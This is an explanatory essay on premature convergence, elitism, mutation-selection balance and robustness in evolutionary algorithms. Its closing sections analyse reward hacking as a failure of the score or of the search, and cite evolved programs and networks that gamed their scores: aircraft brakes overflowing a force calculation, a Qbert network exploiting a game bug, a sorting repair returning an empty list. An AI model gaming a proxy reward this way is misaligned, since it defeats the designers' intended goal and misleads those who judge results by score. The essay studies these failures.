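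If the program stores the best string found so far, the probability that it has stored the optimum tends to 1 as the search continues. The stored string need not breed or even belong to the population. Rudolph's proof does not cover elitism in which the best string also breeds, because this changes how the search moves, but he cites earlier proofs that cover this case.

*Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* extends the negative result to algorithms that rescale their scores. The result holds even if the mutation and crossover rates follow a schedule, as long as the mutation rate stays above some positive minimum. However, evolutionary algorithms in general don't always need elitism to guarantee convergence. Rudolph's *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies* gives conditions under which algorithms that can lose their best string still converge.

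A guarantee in the limit is little help in a run of a few hundred generations. Rudolph points out that one could simply check every string in a finite search space. In the two-peak example, that takes 1,048,576 evaluations, as many as about 10,500 generations of 100 strings. Mutation would take far longer to produce the exploit from an honest population. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, even the nearest honest string turns into the exploit only about once in 17 trillion copies, or once in some 170 billion generations.

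The guarantee also applies to the score, not the true objective. In this example, an elitist algorithm is certain to find the exploit eventually.

### Does discarding the best string help?

A population that always keeps its best string may stay at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. In comma selection, which is common in evolution strategies, the parents produce a larger number of children by mutation, and the best children replace all the parents, even any that were fitter. This lets the search leave a local optimum. Plus selection, the elitist counterpart, chooses the survivors from parents and children together.

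How comma selection behaves depends mainly on the number of children per parent. When mutation makes one change per string on average, a child is an exact copy of its parent with probability of about 1/e, so a parent needs about 2.7 children on average to leave one exact copy. If the ratio is clearly below 2.7, the population loses good strings faster than it copies them, and Per Kristian Lehre proved that the search then takes exponential time on any function without a huge number of optima. If the ratio is clearly above 2.7 and there are enough children overall, the algorithm rarely loses its best string for long and behaves much like an elitist one.

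Between these extremes, occasionally losing the best solution does not help on Jump either. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2021) proves that, for nearly all gap sizes and realistic numbers of children, comma selection with at least two children per parent takes at least as long as plus selection, apart from lower-order terms. A population that steps down into the gap soon returns to the strings with k zeros, because climbing leads there from everywhere except the optimum and its n immediate neighbours.

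On other functions, accepting a lower score can lead to a better one. In the Cliff function, the score rises with the number of 1s until a third of the bits are still 0, drops by n/3, and then rises again. A search that accepts this one drop can climb the rest of the way to the optimum. Jens Jägersküpper and Tobias Storch proved that comma selection with one parent and 5 ln n children needs at most order n^25 evaluations, while plus selection almost always needs at least n^(n/4). The second expression is far larger for long strings, but at n = 100 both expressions equal 10^50.

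Doerr also discusses the trap function, whose score leads the search away from the optimum. With one parent and one child, comma selection accepts every child and becomes a random walk. The walk takes about 1.6 × 2^n evaluations to find the optimum, far fewer than elitist algorithms typically need but more than checking every string once.

*Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) shows a more practical advantage of non-elitism. Its test function, DeceivingLeadingBlocks, divides an n-bit string into two-bit blocks and rewards setting them to 11 from left to right, but in the first incomplete block, 00 scores higher than 01 or 10. Elitist algorithms that keep one string and mutate it, treating all positions and both bit values alike, need time of order n³. The Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts a worse string, needs only order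 n² because it can change 00 to 01, losing one point, and then reach 11 with one more flip.

Discarding the best string helps when a slightly worse one can lead, through further improvements, to a better one. Doerr suspects that difficult practical problems are more like Jump, where improvements from nearby strings lead back to the local optimum, but leaves the judgement to the reader.

An elitist algorithm can also explore by favouring strings other than its best as parents. Opris and Antipov describe work by Dogan Corus and colleagues on a mutation-only algorithm that never deletes its best string but gives the worst strings priority in reproduction. It can escape local optima and find several optima in one run, but it is slower on easy problems. When the score is the number of 1s, it takes time of order N n log n with N strings of n bits, compared with N n + n log n when parents are chosen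 at random.

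## When does a population converge too early?

Successful runs also converge. Once a genetic algorithm has found the best possible string, selection fills the population with near-copies of it, and keeping the population varied no longer helps. Eshelman points out in *The CHC Adaptive Search Algorithm* that an algorithm cannot give more trials to the patterns that good strings share without converging on those patterns, so convergence can mean progress as well as stagnation. Convergence is premature only if there are better-scoring strings that crossover and mutation will rarely reach.

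### Why measuring diversity is not enough

In his 1975 thesis, Kenneth De Jong counted a position as converged when 95% of the population share the same value there. This criterion is easy to compute because it requires no knowledge of the problem, but for the same reason it does not show whether the population converged too early. In the two-peak example, 100 copies of the exploit and 100 copies of a single honest string both have all 20 positions converged, but only the honest population has converged prematurely. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) therefore distinguishes the loss of diversity, or "gene convergence", from premature convergence, and warns that gene convergence does not show whether the population has reached a local or a global optimum.

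The criterion can also miss premature convergence. On the honest peak, mutation keeps the last ten positions mixed, so at most half of the string counts as converged even though the population is stuck. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, then on average about 95% of the children of identical parents keep the parents' value at any given position, so even a completely converged population stays close to the threshold.

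Another possible test is whether scores are still improving. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) describes premature convergence as the stage at which most candidates are genetically similar and most mutations fail to raise the score. But a population at the global optimum also fits that description, as well as the one in *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of the field, which describes the population as concentrating in a very narrow region.

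Diagnosing premature convergence requires a better-scoring string from elsewhere, such as a known optimum or another run. If ten runs end at a score of 10 and an eleventh reaches 12, the first ten probably converged prematurely, but those ten alone could not have shown this. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a global optimum than it looks, because they may all have got stuck at the same local optimum.

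### Small populations

A small population may never contain the pattern that the best solution requires. If that pattern is 1s at three particular positions, there is a 26% chance that none of ten random strings has it, compared with 2% for 30 strings. Drift also removes variants faster when there are fewer copies of them.

Sudholt reviews proofs about the TwoMax function, which counts the 1s and the 0s in a string and takes the larger number as the score. The function has two hills, one with the string of all 1s at the top and the other with the string of all 0s. The basic algorithm picks parents at random, mutates them and deletes the lowest-scoring string. Selection is mild, but if the population is small compared with n/log n, for strings of n bits, it almost always ends up entirely on one hill. Copies of the first string to reach a top displace the lower-scoring strings on the other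 hill, and mutation must then flip all n bits at once to reach the other top. Losing a hill does not lower the best score reached when the two tops score the same. In an earlier version of the problem, one top scored slightly higher, so about half of such runs would finish on the lower hill.

Banning duplicate strings does little to help. With 100 bits, each top has 100 strings one bit flip below it, more than enough to fill a small population. Allowing only one string per score also fails, because descendants of the first string to reach a top spread back down its hill and displace strings with the same scores on the other hill.

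Deterministic crowding is more effective. Each child competes only with its own parent, so a string on one hill cannot displace a string on the other. With mutation alone, ten strings find both tops with a probability of at least 99.8%, and two strings do so half the time. However, crowding without crossover is the same as running separate hill climbers. A line of descent that has settled on the lower hill stays there, and the search keeps evaluating its strings without using anything found on the better hill.

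### Too much selection for the mutation rate

Strong selection does less harm if mutation replaces what it removes, but the right balance can be hard to find. Lehre and Yao (2018), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, study an algorithm with linear ranking and mutation but no crossover or elitism. Two numbers control it:

- η, the expected number of copies of the top-ranked string, which is above 1 and at most 2.
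- χ, the mutation rate.

Their function scores most strings by the number of 1s before the first 0. The exceptions are the optimal strings, which start with a few 0s and then have 1s up to a fraction σ of the string's length. Soon after that point, they must also have a short stretch without too many 1s.

A child keeps its parent's first σn bits intact with probability about e^(−χσ), so the top-ranked string leaves about ηe^(−χσ) children that still have them. If that number is 1, the population settles at about σn leading 1s, and mutation can produce an optimal string by flipping the first few bits. With weaker selection, mutation destroys the leading 1s before the population gets that far. With much stronger selection, the population goes past σn leading 1s and fills the next stretch with 1s too, so flipping the first few bits no longer produces an optimal string.

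Lehre and Yao prove that the algorithm almost always finds an optimum in polynomial time when η = e^(χσ), if the population has at least n strings and at most a fixed power of n. The time becomes exponential if selection is weaker than this by any constant amount, or clearly too strong. They describe this as a narrow critical interval for the ratio of selection pressure to mutation rate, η/χ. For σ = 1/2 and η = 1.5, the algorithm works at a mutation rate of about 0.81 but takes exponential time above that rate or below about 0.45. To avoid exponential time, η/χ must therefore lie between about 1.85 and 3.4. The proof guarantees success only at the lower end of this range, and the values between the two ends are unanalysed.

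Only the failure from excessive selection resembles premature convergence. When selection is too weak, the population never accumulates enough 1s. Lehre and Yao built the function to be sensitive, so the theorem doesn't show how often practical problems behave this way. It does show that no single setting suits every problem, because the right balance depends on σ.

Restarts avoid a constant balance by saving mutation until the population is stuck. Eshelman's CHC normally uses no mutation. It pairs parents at random but lets them breed only if they differ at enough positions. Whenever a generation adds no new string to the population, CHC relaxes this requirement. If several generations add no new string once the requirement is gone, CHC keeps one copy of its best string and replaces the rest of the population with copies in which 35% of the bits have been flipped at random.

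Eshelman compared CHC with a traditional genetic algorithm on ten functions. For each function, the traditional algorithm used the best of 840 combinations of settings, while CHC used the same settings throughout. On a 30-city route-planning problem, CHC found the best known route in 29 of 50 runs and the traditional algorithm in one. CHC was already well ahead when it first restarted, so restarts don't fully explain the difference. The extra variety slowed CHC on the easiest function, a smooth one with a single peak, where it needed 1,089 evaluations on average and the traditional algorithm needed 805. A restart also discards every string except the best, so any half-finished alternatives are lost.

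### One well-mixed population

In a single population, every string can compete with every other, so one string's descendants can spread everywhere within the takeover time. Island models slow this spread by dividing the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange strings.

Sudholt describes a search that builds a route using every edge of a graph exactly once. The graph consists of two equal loops that meet at one point. When the growing route first reaches that point, it has a one in three chance of closing its current loop instead of continuing into the other. The search can recover by moving the route's start around the loop, but the expected time rises from order m³ to order m⁴ for a graph with m edges. With five isolated islands, the chance that all of them close the loop too early is 1 in 243.

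Frequent exchange removes this advantage. The first island to reach the junction may copy its choice to all the others before they improve, which brings the expected time back to nearly m⁴. Isolation also has a drawback, since five islands use five times as many evaluations per generation as one.

Sometimes islands must exchange strings to succeed. Lässig and Sudholt designed a function that divides the string into blocks, which the search solves in order. In each block the search drifts towards either 1s or 0s, with roughly equal chances, and 0s lead to a local optimum. An isolated island would get 20 blocks right about once in a million runs. If migration happens once per block, islands that drifted towards 1s can replace those that drifted towards 0s, but if it happens before the difference shows in the scores, the islands with 0s may replace the others. The designer has to match the migration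 interval to the problem, usually without knowing the problem's structure.

### Deceptive problems

In a deceptive problem, partial patterns that score well lead away from the best solution. Eshelman tests CHC on a three-bit example by David Goldberg:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111, but at every position, strings with a 0 score higher on average than strings with a 1. Strings that start with 0 average 19, and strings that start with 1 average 11. The averages are 17 and 13 for the second position, and 16 and 14 for the third. The same is true of pairs, since strings with 1s in any two given positions average 15, while strings with 0s there average at least 21.

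Suppose a very large population starts with equal numbers of all eight strings and uses proportional selection. Selection alone raises the share of 111 from 12.5% to 25% in one generation, and 111 eventually takes over. If crossover completely reshuffles the positions after each round of selection, the share of 111 falls to 7.4%, 2.9% and 0.7% over three generations, while the share of 000 rises to 19%, 32% and 48%. This happens because crossover keeps breaking up 111, and its pieces score badly in other strings. Once the population is all 000, flipping any one bit lowers the score. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, only one copy in 8,000 turns into 111.

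The order of the bits also affects how deceptive the problem is in practice. Goldberg joined ten of these problems into a 30-bit string. A traditional genetic algorithm solved the combined problem in about 40,000 evaluations when the three bits of each problem were adjacent, but converged on all 0s when they were ten places apart. A single random cut can fall at any of 29 points, of which only 2 split up three adjacent bits, while 20 split up bits at positions 1, 11 and 21.

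CHC's usual crossover ignores the position of bits, so their order makes no difference. With its standard restarts, which flip 35% of the bits, CHC solved 86% of the three-bit problems within 50,000 evaluations. When each restart flipped 15% instead, it solved all of them, in about 21,000 evaluations on average. But on a five-bit trap by Gunar Liepins, CHC with the same crossover solved no more than 26% of the problems at any of the three restart settings.

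Fitness sharing makes crowded regions less attractive by dividing each string's score by the sum of its similarities to every member of the population, including itself. For instance, identical strings could have a similarity of 1, strings one flip apart 0.5, and all others 0. In a population of 99 copies of 000 and one 001, each 000 has a shared score of 28/99.5, or about 0.28, while 001 has 26/50.5, or about 0.51. Selection therefore favours 001 despite its lower original score, which helps because 001 needs only two flips to become 111, and this happens in about one copy in 420. Sharing cannot make selection favour 011, which is only one flip from 111, because its score of 0 stays 0 after division.

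Sudholt reports that sharing finds both tops of TwoMax with as few as three strings. Even if the whole population starts on one hill, its lowest-scoring string eventually moves back down and up the other side. But sharing needs a useful measure of similarity, and 100 strings give 4,950 pairs to compare. Sharing can also lose its best solution if a top string produces many copies at once, because the copies reduce one another's shared scores so much that slightly worse neighbours replace them all. A safer version chooses the best combination of survivors instead of scoring strings one by one, but with 100 parents and 100 children there are about 9 × 10^58 combinations.

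### Several remedies on one task

Wang, Hu and Bing compared several remedies in a search that improves prompts for language models by deleting words or parts of words. Each prompt starts with a worked example of the task. Each mutation deletes one to four of these pieces, and there is no crossover. They tested it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews. By default, the search had a population of 30 prompts, produced 50 children per generation and tried up to 10,000 prompts.

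The basic algorithm let parents compete with their children for survival. Five variants added other features:

- choosing parents at random
- choosing parents at random and forbidding repeated deletions
- temporarily enlarging the population when progress stopped
- replacing the whole population with mutated children after five stagnant generations
- fitness sharing

Wang and colleagues compared these six designs with two versions of their own method, "regularized evolution", in which only new children can enter the next population. Most of the six ended with lower scores than both versions, averaged over three starting prompts. All except the restarting variant made little progress in shortening the prompts between 4,000 and 10,000 trials. Fitness sharing was slow, which they tentatively attribute to the scale of the scores. They plot the scores without giving final values, so the size of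 the differences is unclear.

The results favour discarding parents, but they don't show it is generally the best remedy. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, chosen to highlight the other methods' weaknesses. Prompt length is also a biased measure of progress here. Since mutation can only delete, discarding every parent shortens the longest prompt in the population each generation, whether or not the score improves. Losing a good prompt also does little harm here, because the program records every prompt it tries and picks the best one at the end.

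### Converging on time, onto an exploit

Every definition of premature convergence in this section refers only to the score. Suppose the designer in Goldberg's example wanted 000, and a bug gave 111 its score of 30. If the population settled on 111, these definitions would not count its convergence as premature, even though 111 is an exploit. More restarts or islands would only confirm that no string scores higher.

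Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search can exploit its score, which they calculate from a small number of examples. Before choosing a final prompt, they therefore compare the accuracy of the top 5% or 10% of prompts by score on 200 held-out examples. This check can reject a prompt that exploits the score even if the search has converged well, provided the shortlist contains a better one.

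## Does evolutionary search prefer narrow peaks or broad ones?

Mutation gives broad peaks an advantage, because mutated offspring are more likely to fall off a narrow one. Without mutation, a peak's width makes no difference to selection, because every copy stays on its parent's peak. Whether a population settles on a high, narrow peak or a lower, broader one therefore depends on the mutation rate, the selection scheme and whether the algorithm always keeps its best string.

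### The error threshold

In 1971 Manfred Eigen analysed a simple system of replicating molecules and found a critical mutation rate, now called the error threshold. Below this rate, the population keeps a steady share of the fastest-replicating molecule, along with many close mutants. Above it, the population becomes completely random, even though that molecule still replicates fastest.

Cerf (2014), in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, proves a similar result for genetic algorithms. Suppose that the best string fills σ places among the parents on average, that crossover happens with probability c, and that each of n bits flips with probability u. The result depends on

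π = σ(1 − c)(1 − u)^n,

which is roughly the number of intact offspring that the best string leaves. For tournaments, σ is the tournament size. If π is below 1 and the peak is a single string, a lone copy of that string very probably disappears within a few generations. If π is above 1, the string has a fixed chance of spreading to a sizeable share of the population, however large the population is.

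Crossover lowers the mutation rate that a peak can withstand. With tournaments of three, the limit is about 1.10 flips per string without crossover and about 0.59 when crossover produces 40% of the children.

Cerf advises keeping π only slightly above 1, because a higher value risks premature convergence. At that setting, a large population typically retains its best score for a time exponential in the population's size, even without elitism. He warns that these rules come from the mathematics of very large populations and may not carry over to practical problems.

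Proportional selection has no such fixed threshold because a string's number of copies depends on the population's average score. *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection* (2015) finds that the survival of the best strings therefore also depends on how the other strings score.

A mutation rate above the threshold removes good solutions along with exploits. Dang and Lehre (2016) prove in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* that, with tournaments of two, any fixed rate clearly above ln 2 (about 0.69) makes the search time exponential on every function with a single best string, if the search starts far from that string.

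### The two-peak example with mutation

In the two-peak example, a string on the honest peak needs only its first ten bits intact and scores 10, while the exploit needs all 20 bits intact and scores 12. At a mutation rate of m flips per string, a child keeps all 20 bits with probability of about e^(−m) and its first ten bits with probability of about e^(−m/2). Under proportional selection, the two kinds therefore grow in proportion to

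12e^(−m) for the exploit and 10e^(−m/2) for honest strings.

The exploit grows faster only if m is below 2 ln 1.2, or about 0.36. At m = 0.1, the exploit rises from 1% to 99% of the strings on the two peaks in about 69 generations. At m = 1, the honest strings make the same rise in about 29 generations.

A population could still stay on the exploit at m = 1 if there were no honest strings, because everything off the peaks scores close to 0. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* therefore distinguishes the error threshold from the critical mutation rate, above which a population can no longer stay on the higher peak but can stay on a flatter one.

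In tournaments of size s, a rare exploit becomes a parent about s times and leaves about se^(−m) intact copies. It spreads only if m is below ln s, which is about 0.69 for tournaments of two, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. The size of the exploit's score doesn't change this threshold. At m = 2, an exploit that gets a score of 1,000,000 from a bug would fill nearly all the parents' places under proportional selection, but it would die out in tournaments of two. Rank-based selection only delays an exploit with an inflated score when selection acts alone, but with enough mutation it can stop a narrow exploit from spreading.

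Even below the limit, the exploit does not fill the whole population, because mutation keeps removing some of its copies. With tournaments of two, if the exploit's share is E, then

next E = (1 − (1 − E)²)e^(−m),

which settles at E = 2 − e^m. Honest strings win only the tournaments that contain no exploit, and their share settles at 2(1 − E) − e^(m/2), or at zero if that is negative.

| Mutation rate m | Exploit | Honest | Neither |
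|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 51% | 49% |

Between about 0.49 and 0.69, the population occupies both peaks at once. At 0.4, the exploit still drives out the honest strings, although proportional selection would already favour them.

Ordinary mutation rates fall on both sides of these limits. Whitley's usual rate of less than 1% per bit gives m below 0.2 for a 20-bit string, so the exploit wins under either scheme. Corne and Lones give 4 to 8%, which puts m between 0.8 and 1.6. Honest strings win under both proportional selection and tournaments of two at 0.8, but at 1.6 the population loses both peaks under tournaments of two.

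Elitism, which carries the best string over unchanged into the next generation, keeps the exploit at any mutation rate, although the exploit may stay rare. If the program carries over one copy, a population of 100 with m = 1 and tournaments of two would contain three or four exploits on average and roughly 25 honest strings.

These calculations assume no crossover, no mutations back onto a peak, and a large population that starts with both kinds of string. The scores and widths are invented, so the example only illustrates a mechanism.

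### Survival of the flattest

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives the general rule behind the first calculation. If every mutation is either harmless or fatal, a strain's growth rate is proportional to its replication speed multiplied by e^(−αm), where α is the proportion of mutations that are fatal. In the two-peak example, α is 1 for the exploit and 1/2 for the honest strings. A slower but more robust strain wins once m exceeds ln(faster speed / slower speed) divided by the difference in α.

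They also review an experiment that they and three colleagues published in 2001. It used digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. The researchers evolved each of 40 ancestors separately at a low and a high mutation rate for 1,000 generations, keeping all other conditions the same. The high rate was four times the low one, according to Caltech, where several of the researchers worked.

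The organisms from the low-rate runs tended to replicate faster. With mutation switched off, they were at least 50% faster than their counterparts in 12 of the 40 pairs, and more than ten times faster in two of those 12. The researchers then had the two organisms in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster organism won at low rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. The researchers called this effect "survival of the flattest" because the slower organisms were on lower but flatter peaks.

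Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the 12 competitions and confirmed the effect. However, the mutation rate at which the slower organism began to win depended on the random priority that the software gives each organism before first measuring its fitness. The original study had used the same priorities in every competition between a given pair. With new random priorities each time, the average rate at which the slower organism began to win among 3,600 organisms rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. For one pair, the rate was 0.5 instead of 3.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

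The two studies of critical rates also differ on population size. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports the relationship described in its title, but Comas and colleagues found no general effect. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only one organism's switching point was significantly related to population size.

Populations on steep fitness peaks can outcompete populations on flatter ones. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulations of replicating sequences in which populations on steep peaks competed with populations on flat peaks that replicated at comparable overall rates. The steep populations won quickly in all cases but one, where the mutation rate was very close to the steep population's error threshold.

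Selection for robustness can also happen within a peak. Wilke and Adami describe work by Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues on networks of equally fit strings, where two strings are linked if a single mutation turns one into the other. Strings with many neighbours in the network lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so the population gathers where the network is densest. In the limit, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links determines how many offspring stay on the network. The honest peak in the two-peak example has no denser part, because ten of the 20 possible flips keep any honest string on the peak. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar shift in an experiment with a high mutation rate. Fatal mutations became rarer over time, and harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common.

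A robust strain doesn't need to be common at the start to take over. Wilke and Adami report that a single slower mutant has a chance of taking over exactly when the strain it founds would outgrow the established one, and that its own replication speed has little effect on that chance. An honest string that appeared among exploits at m = 1 could therefore take over, but producing one from the exploit takes at least ten simultaneous flips.

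*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that survival of the flattest is compatible with survival of the fittest. It treats robustness as a component of fitness alongside replication speed, so the flattest strain can also be the fittest at high mutation rates.

### Leaving sparse peaks

If a population is on a misleading peak, a lower mutation rate may trap it there, while a higher one may prevent it from staying at the true optimum. Dang and Lehre study a problem much like the two-peak example. The score is the number of 1s before the first 0, except that the string of all 0s has a planted score of k. An elitist algorithm that starts on the planted peak must produce at least k leading 1s in one step to leave it, so the expected time to do so is at least n raised to a power proportional to k.

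Dang and Lehre prove that, for some settings, a non-elitist algorithm solves the problem efficiently if each string carries its own mutation rate, which its offspring usually inherit. A high rate removes strings from the planted peak, where changing any bit lowers fitness, but spares strings whose fitness depends on only a few leading 1s. A low rate then preserves the longer runs of 1s.

Choosing between the two rates at random for each child does not work as well. A child stays intact 67% of the time at a rate of about 0.4 and 32% of the time at about 1.13, for an average slightly below half. With tournaments of two, the best string then leaves slightly less than one intact copy on average, so its line dies out. If offspring instead inherit their parent's rate, strings with the lower rate can take over.

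Doerr had suggested that theorists had found little evidence for non-elitism because it may be less profitable than people generally think. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021), in *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions*, instead prove an exponential advantage on a broad class of problems. In these problems, a chain of small steps leads to the optimum, but some strings early in the chain score higher than later ones. The definition puts two main conditions on the chain:

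- The misleading strings are sparse. From any one of them, at most a fraction ε of the strings at any given distance are also misleading.
- The lower-scoring regions beyond them are dense. At least a fraction α of the single-bit flips to any string there lead to another string in the same region or further along.

Every elitist algorithm of a very general type needs exponential time on some problems in this class. Neither banning duplicates nor deterministic crowding helps one common elitist genetic algorithm.

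With tournaments of three and no elitism, the expected time is polynomial for α = 1/4 and ε = 7/100,000 at a mutation rate of 1.09812, just below ln 3. A few strings stay on the misleading peak, but their share stops growing while it is still tiny. The rest of the population can cross the lower region because more of its offspring remain there after mutation.

For this balance to hold, each copy of a string must leave fewer offspring as copies become more common, which happens in tournaments. Under comma selection, each selected parent has the same expected number of children, so copies of a misleading string multiply until they are the only parents. A mutation rate high enough to prevent this also makes the algorithm lose narrow optima. Dang and colleagues prove that comma selection takes exponential time on problems in the class.

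The settings in the theorem are extreme. At a rate of 1.09812, the best string leaves only about 1.0005 intact offspring on average. With so small a margin, the proof needs a population of more than a billion, though a smaller one might be enough in practice. Dang, Eremeev and colleagues acknowledge in *Fast Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms with Power-law Ranking Selection* that the earlier analysis assumes weak selection and mutation rates carefully chosen to be close to the error threshold. *Escaping Local Optima with Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* does report experiments on set cover, a standard combinatorial problem, in which non-elitist algorithms could outperform elitist ones.

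The theorem also assumes that the misleading strings score lower than the final optimum, so it does not apply when an exploit has the highest score of all.

### Many small errors in the score

Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024), in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, study a score with many scattered peaks. A bit string's score is its number of 1s, but each string also has a small chance of receiving a random bonus, fixed before the search begins. If the true objective is the number of 1s, each bonus is an error in the proxy reward.

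The study compares two algorithms that keep a single parent. The elitist version replaces the parent only with a child that scores at least as well. After it lands on a string with a bonus, it could escape by finding a string with enough extra 1s to make up for the bonus, but close to the optimum few 0s remain to flip. It usually finds a string with a slightly larger bonus first. That string typically has fewer 1s, so the true value falls even as the proxy reward rises. The new peak is harder to leave, and the process repeats.

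With exponentially distributed bonuses, the elitist version almost always takes longer than any polynomial in n even to get close to the string of all 1s. The comma version replaces its parent every generation and reaches a score close to n in order n log n evaluations, however large the bonuses are. It needs enough children per generation to make progress, but not so many that at least one is nearly always an exact copy of its parent. The large gap between the two versions also depends on the bonuses varying in size. If every bonus is the same size, the elitist version is slower by a factor of at most order n log n.

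Comma selection therefore works when the peaks are scattered single strings, but it fails on some of the problems that Dang and colleagues study. Doerr found that it doesn't help on Jump either. Whether discarding the best string helps depends on what surrounds the peak as well as how narrow the peak is.

### Three kinds of width

An exploit can be narrow in several senses. One concerns its width in the encoding, which is the proportion of small changes to a string that leave it on the peak. The error threshold and the calculations for the two-peak example depend on this width. A researcher can estimate it by scoring many slightly mutated copies of an exploit.

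Width in behaviour is how much a candidate's actions can vary without lowering its score. Suppose an exploit works only if a program overwrites one particular variable. It is narrow in behaviour, but thousands of different programs could contain it, and most edits to the rest of the code might leave it working. Conversely, a robot might earn a high score with many different movements even though its controller is encoded so compactly that almost any bit flip ruins it.

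The encoding can make the same behaviour more or less robust to mutation. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* studies simulated organisms whose genes affect their traits indirectly. When genes interacted less and each affected fewer traits, the organisms became more robust and could stay on a higher peak that they would otherwise have lost. A designer who changes the encoding for convenience may also change which exploits survive mutation.

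The chance of finding a peak depends on the starting population, the operators and the scores of nearby strings. The exploit in the two-peak example is narrow in the encoding and hard to find, because no nearby strings lead to it. In one of the problems that Dang and colleagues study, the trap is a path only one string wide, but an easy climb leads to it, and the population fills it before coming near the far end. In the problem that Lengler and colleagues study, each false peak is a single string, but there are so many that the search is very likely to hit one.

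Mutation favours peaks that are broad in the encoding, whether or not the solutions there are honest. Suppose the string of all 0s were the honest solution, with a score of 12, and the broad peak were an exploit that scored 10 by padding its output. At any mutation rate between 0.36 and the broad peak's own error threshold, proportional selection would favour the exploit, even though the proxy reward correctly scored the honest solution higher. Evolution strategies also tend to favour broad peaks, because they average scores over random perturbations.

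## Is reward hacking a failure of the search or of the score?

Reward hacking depends on an error in the score, but premature convergence, which is a failure of the search, can contribute to it. One way to check whether it did is to ask what a perfect optimiser, which always finds the candidate with the highest possible proxy reward, would return. If it would return the same exploit, premature convergence was not the cause. If it would instead return a candidate that does the task as intended, the search is partly at fault. The exploit's score is still too high, but a stronger search would have moved past it.

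The test is inconclusive when an exploit and an honest candidate tie for the top score, because a perfect optimiser could return either. The result of a real search then depends on which is easier to find. A perfect optimiser might also return a different exploit that scores higher than the one the search found. In that case, premature convergence explains why the search produced one exploit rather than another, but not why it produced an exploit at all.

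### Four combinations

Convergence can be early or complete, and it can end on an honest candidate or an exploit.

| | Honest candidate | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete convergence | Pong players that win every point | Aircraft brakes that overflow a force calculation |
| Early convergence | Seaquest players that run out of oxygen | Maze robots that stop behind a wall near the goal |

The two games come from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which used a simple evolution strategy to train neural networks on Atari games. In each iteration, the program scored 798 randomly perturbed copies of a network and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. In Pong, one of three runs produced a network that scored 21, the maximum, in all 30 evaluation games.

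In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right. The networks occasionally hit an enemy but did not react to the lack of oxygen, so the submarine soon died. This is bad play rather than a trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe the runs keep this strategy because it is easy to find and scores much better than random play.

In the maze experiment from *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, premature convergence caused the failure, because a perfect optimiser would have reached the goal. The failure is a mild kind of exploit, since the score correctly ranked reaching the goal highest and a better search could fix the problem without changing the score.

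Premature convergence can also protect the designer from reward hacking. In the two-peak example, a population that converges on the legitimate peak has a true value of 10, while a perfect optimiser would find the exploit, which has a true value of 0. Improving the search therefore makes the outcome worse if it helps the search find the exploit.

Longer training had a similar effect in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. After one hour, the best of the three runs averaged 8,000 points. After five hours, the best averaged about 263,000, because the network had found a bug in the game.

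### What researchers scored and what evolved

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches with unexpected results. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

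Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, without a long period of convergence, because the evolved programs had found an easy exploit. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. No real stop can involve zero force, so a perfect optimiser would have chosen the overflow too.

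The table applies the test to other cases in the collection. The verdicts are inferences from the reported scores.

| What the researchers scored | What evolved | Would a perfect optimiser return an exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy in an arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | Very probably |
| Height reached by the block that started lowest, as a measure of jumping | A tall pole with a heavy head that toppled and swung its foot into the air | Probably, since it raised scores nearly tenfold |
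| Correct choices about which objects to eat | Networks that alternated between eating and refusing, because food and poison alternated | Probably, since learning about each object can cost mistakes |
| Whether a repaired sorting program's output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Possibly, since a correct repair would tie with it |
| Average ground speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Unclear |

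The falling creatures Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s are the best candidates for premature convergence. Lehman and colleagues' explanation is that a tall body is simpler to evolve than active movement. That explains why the search found falling first, but it leaves open whether falling scored higher than the best possible walk. If a good walker would have scored higher, a better search might have solved the problem.

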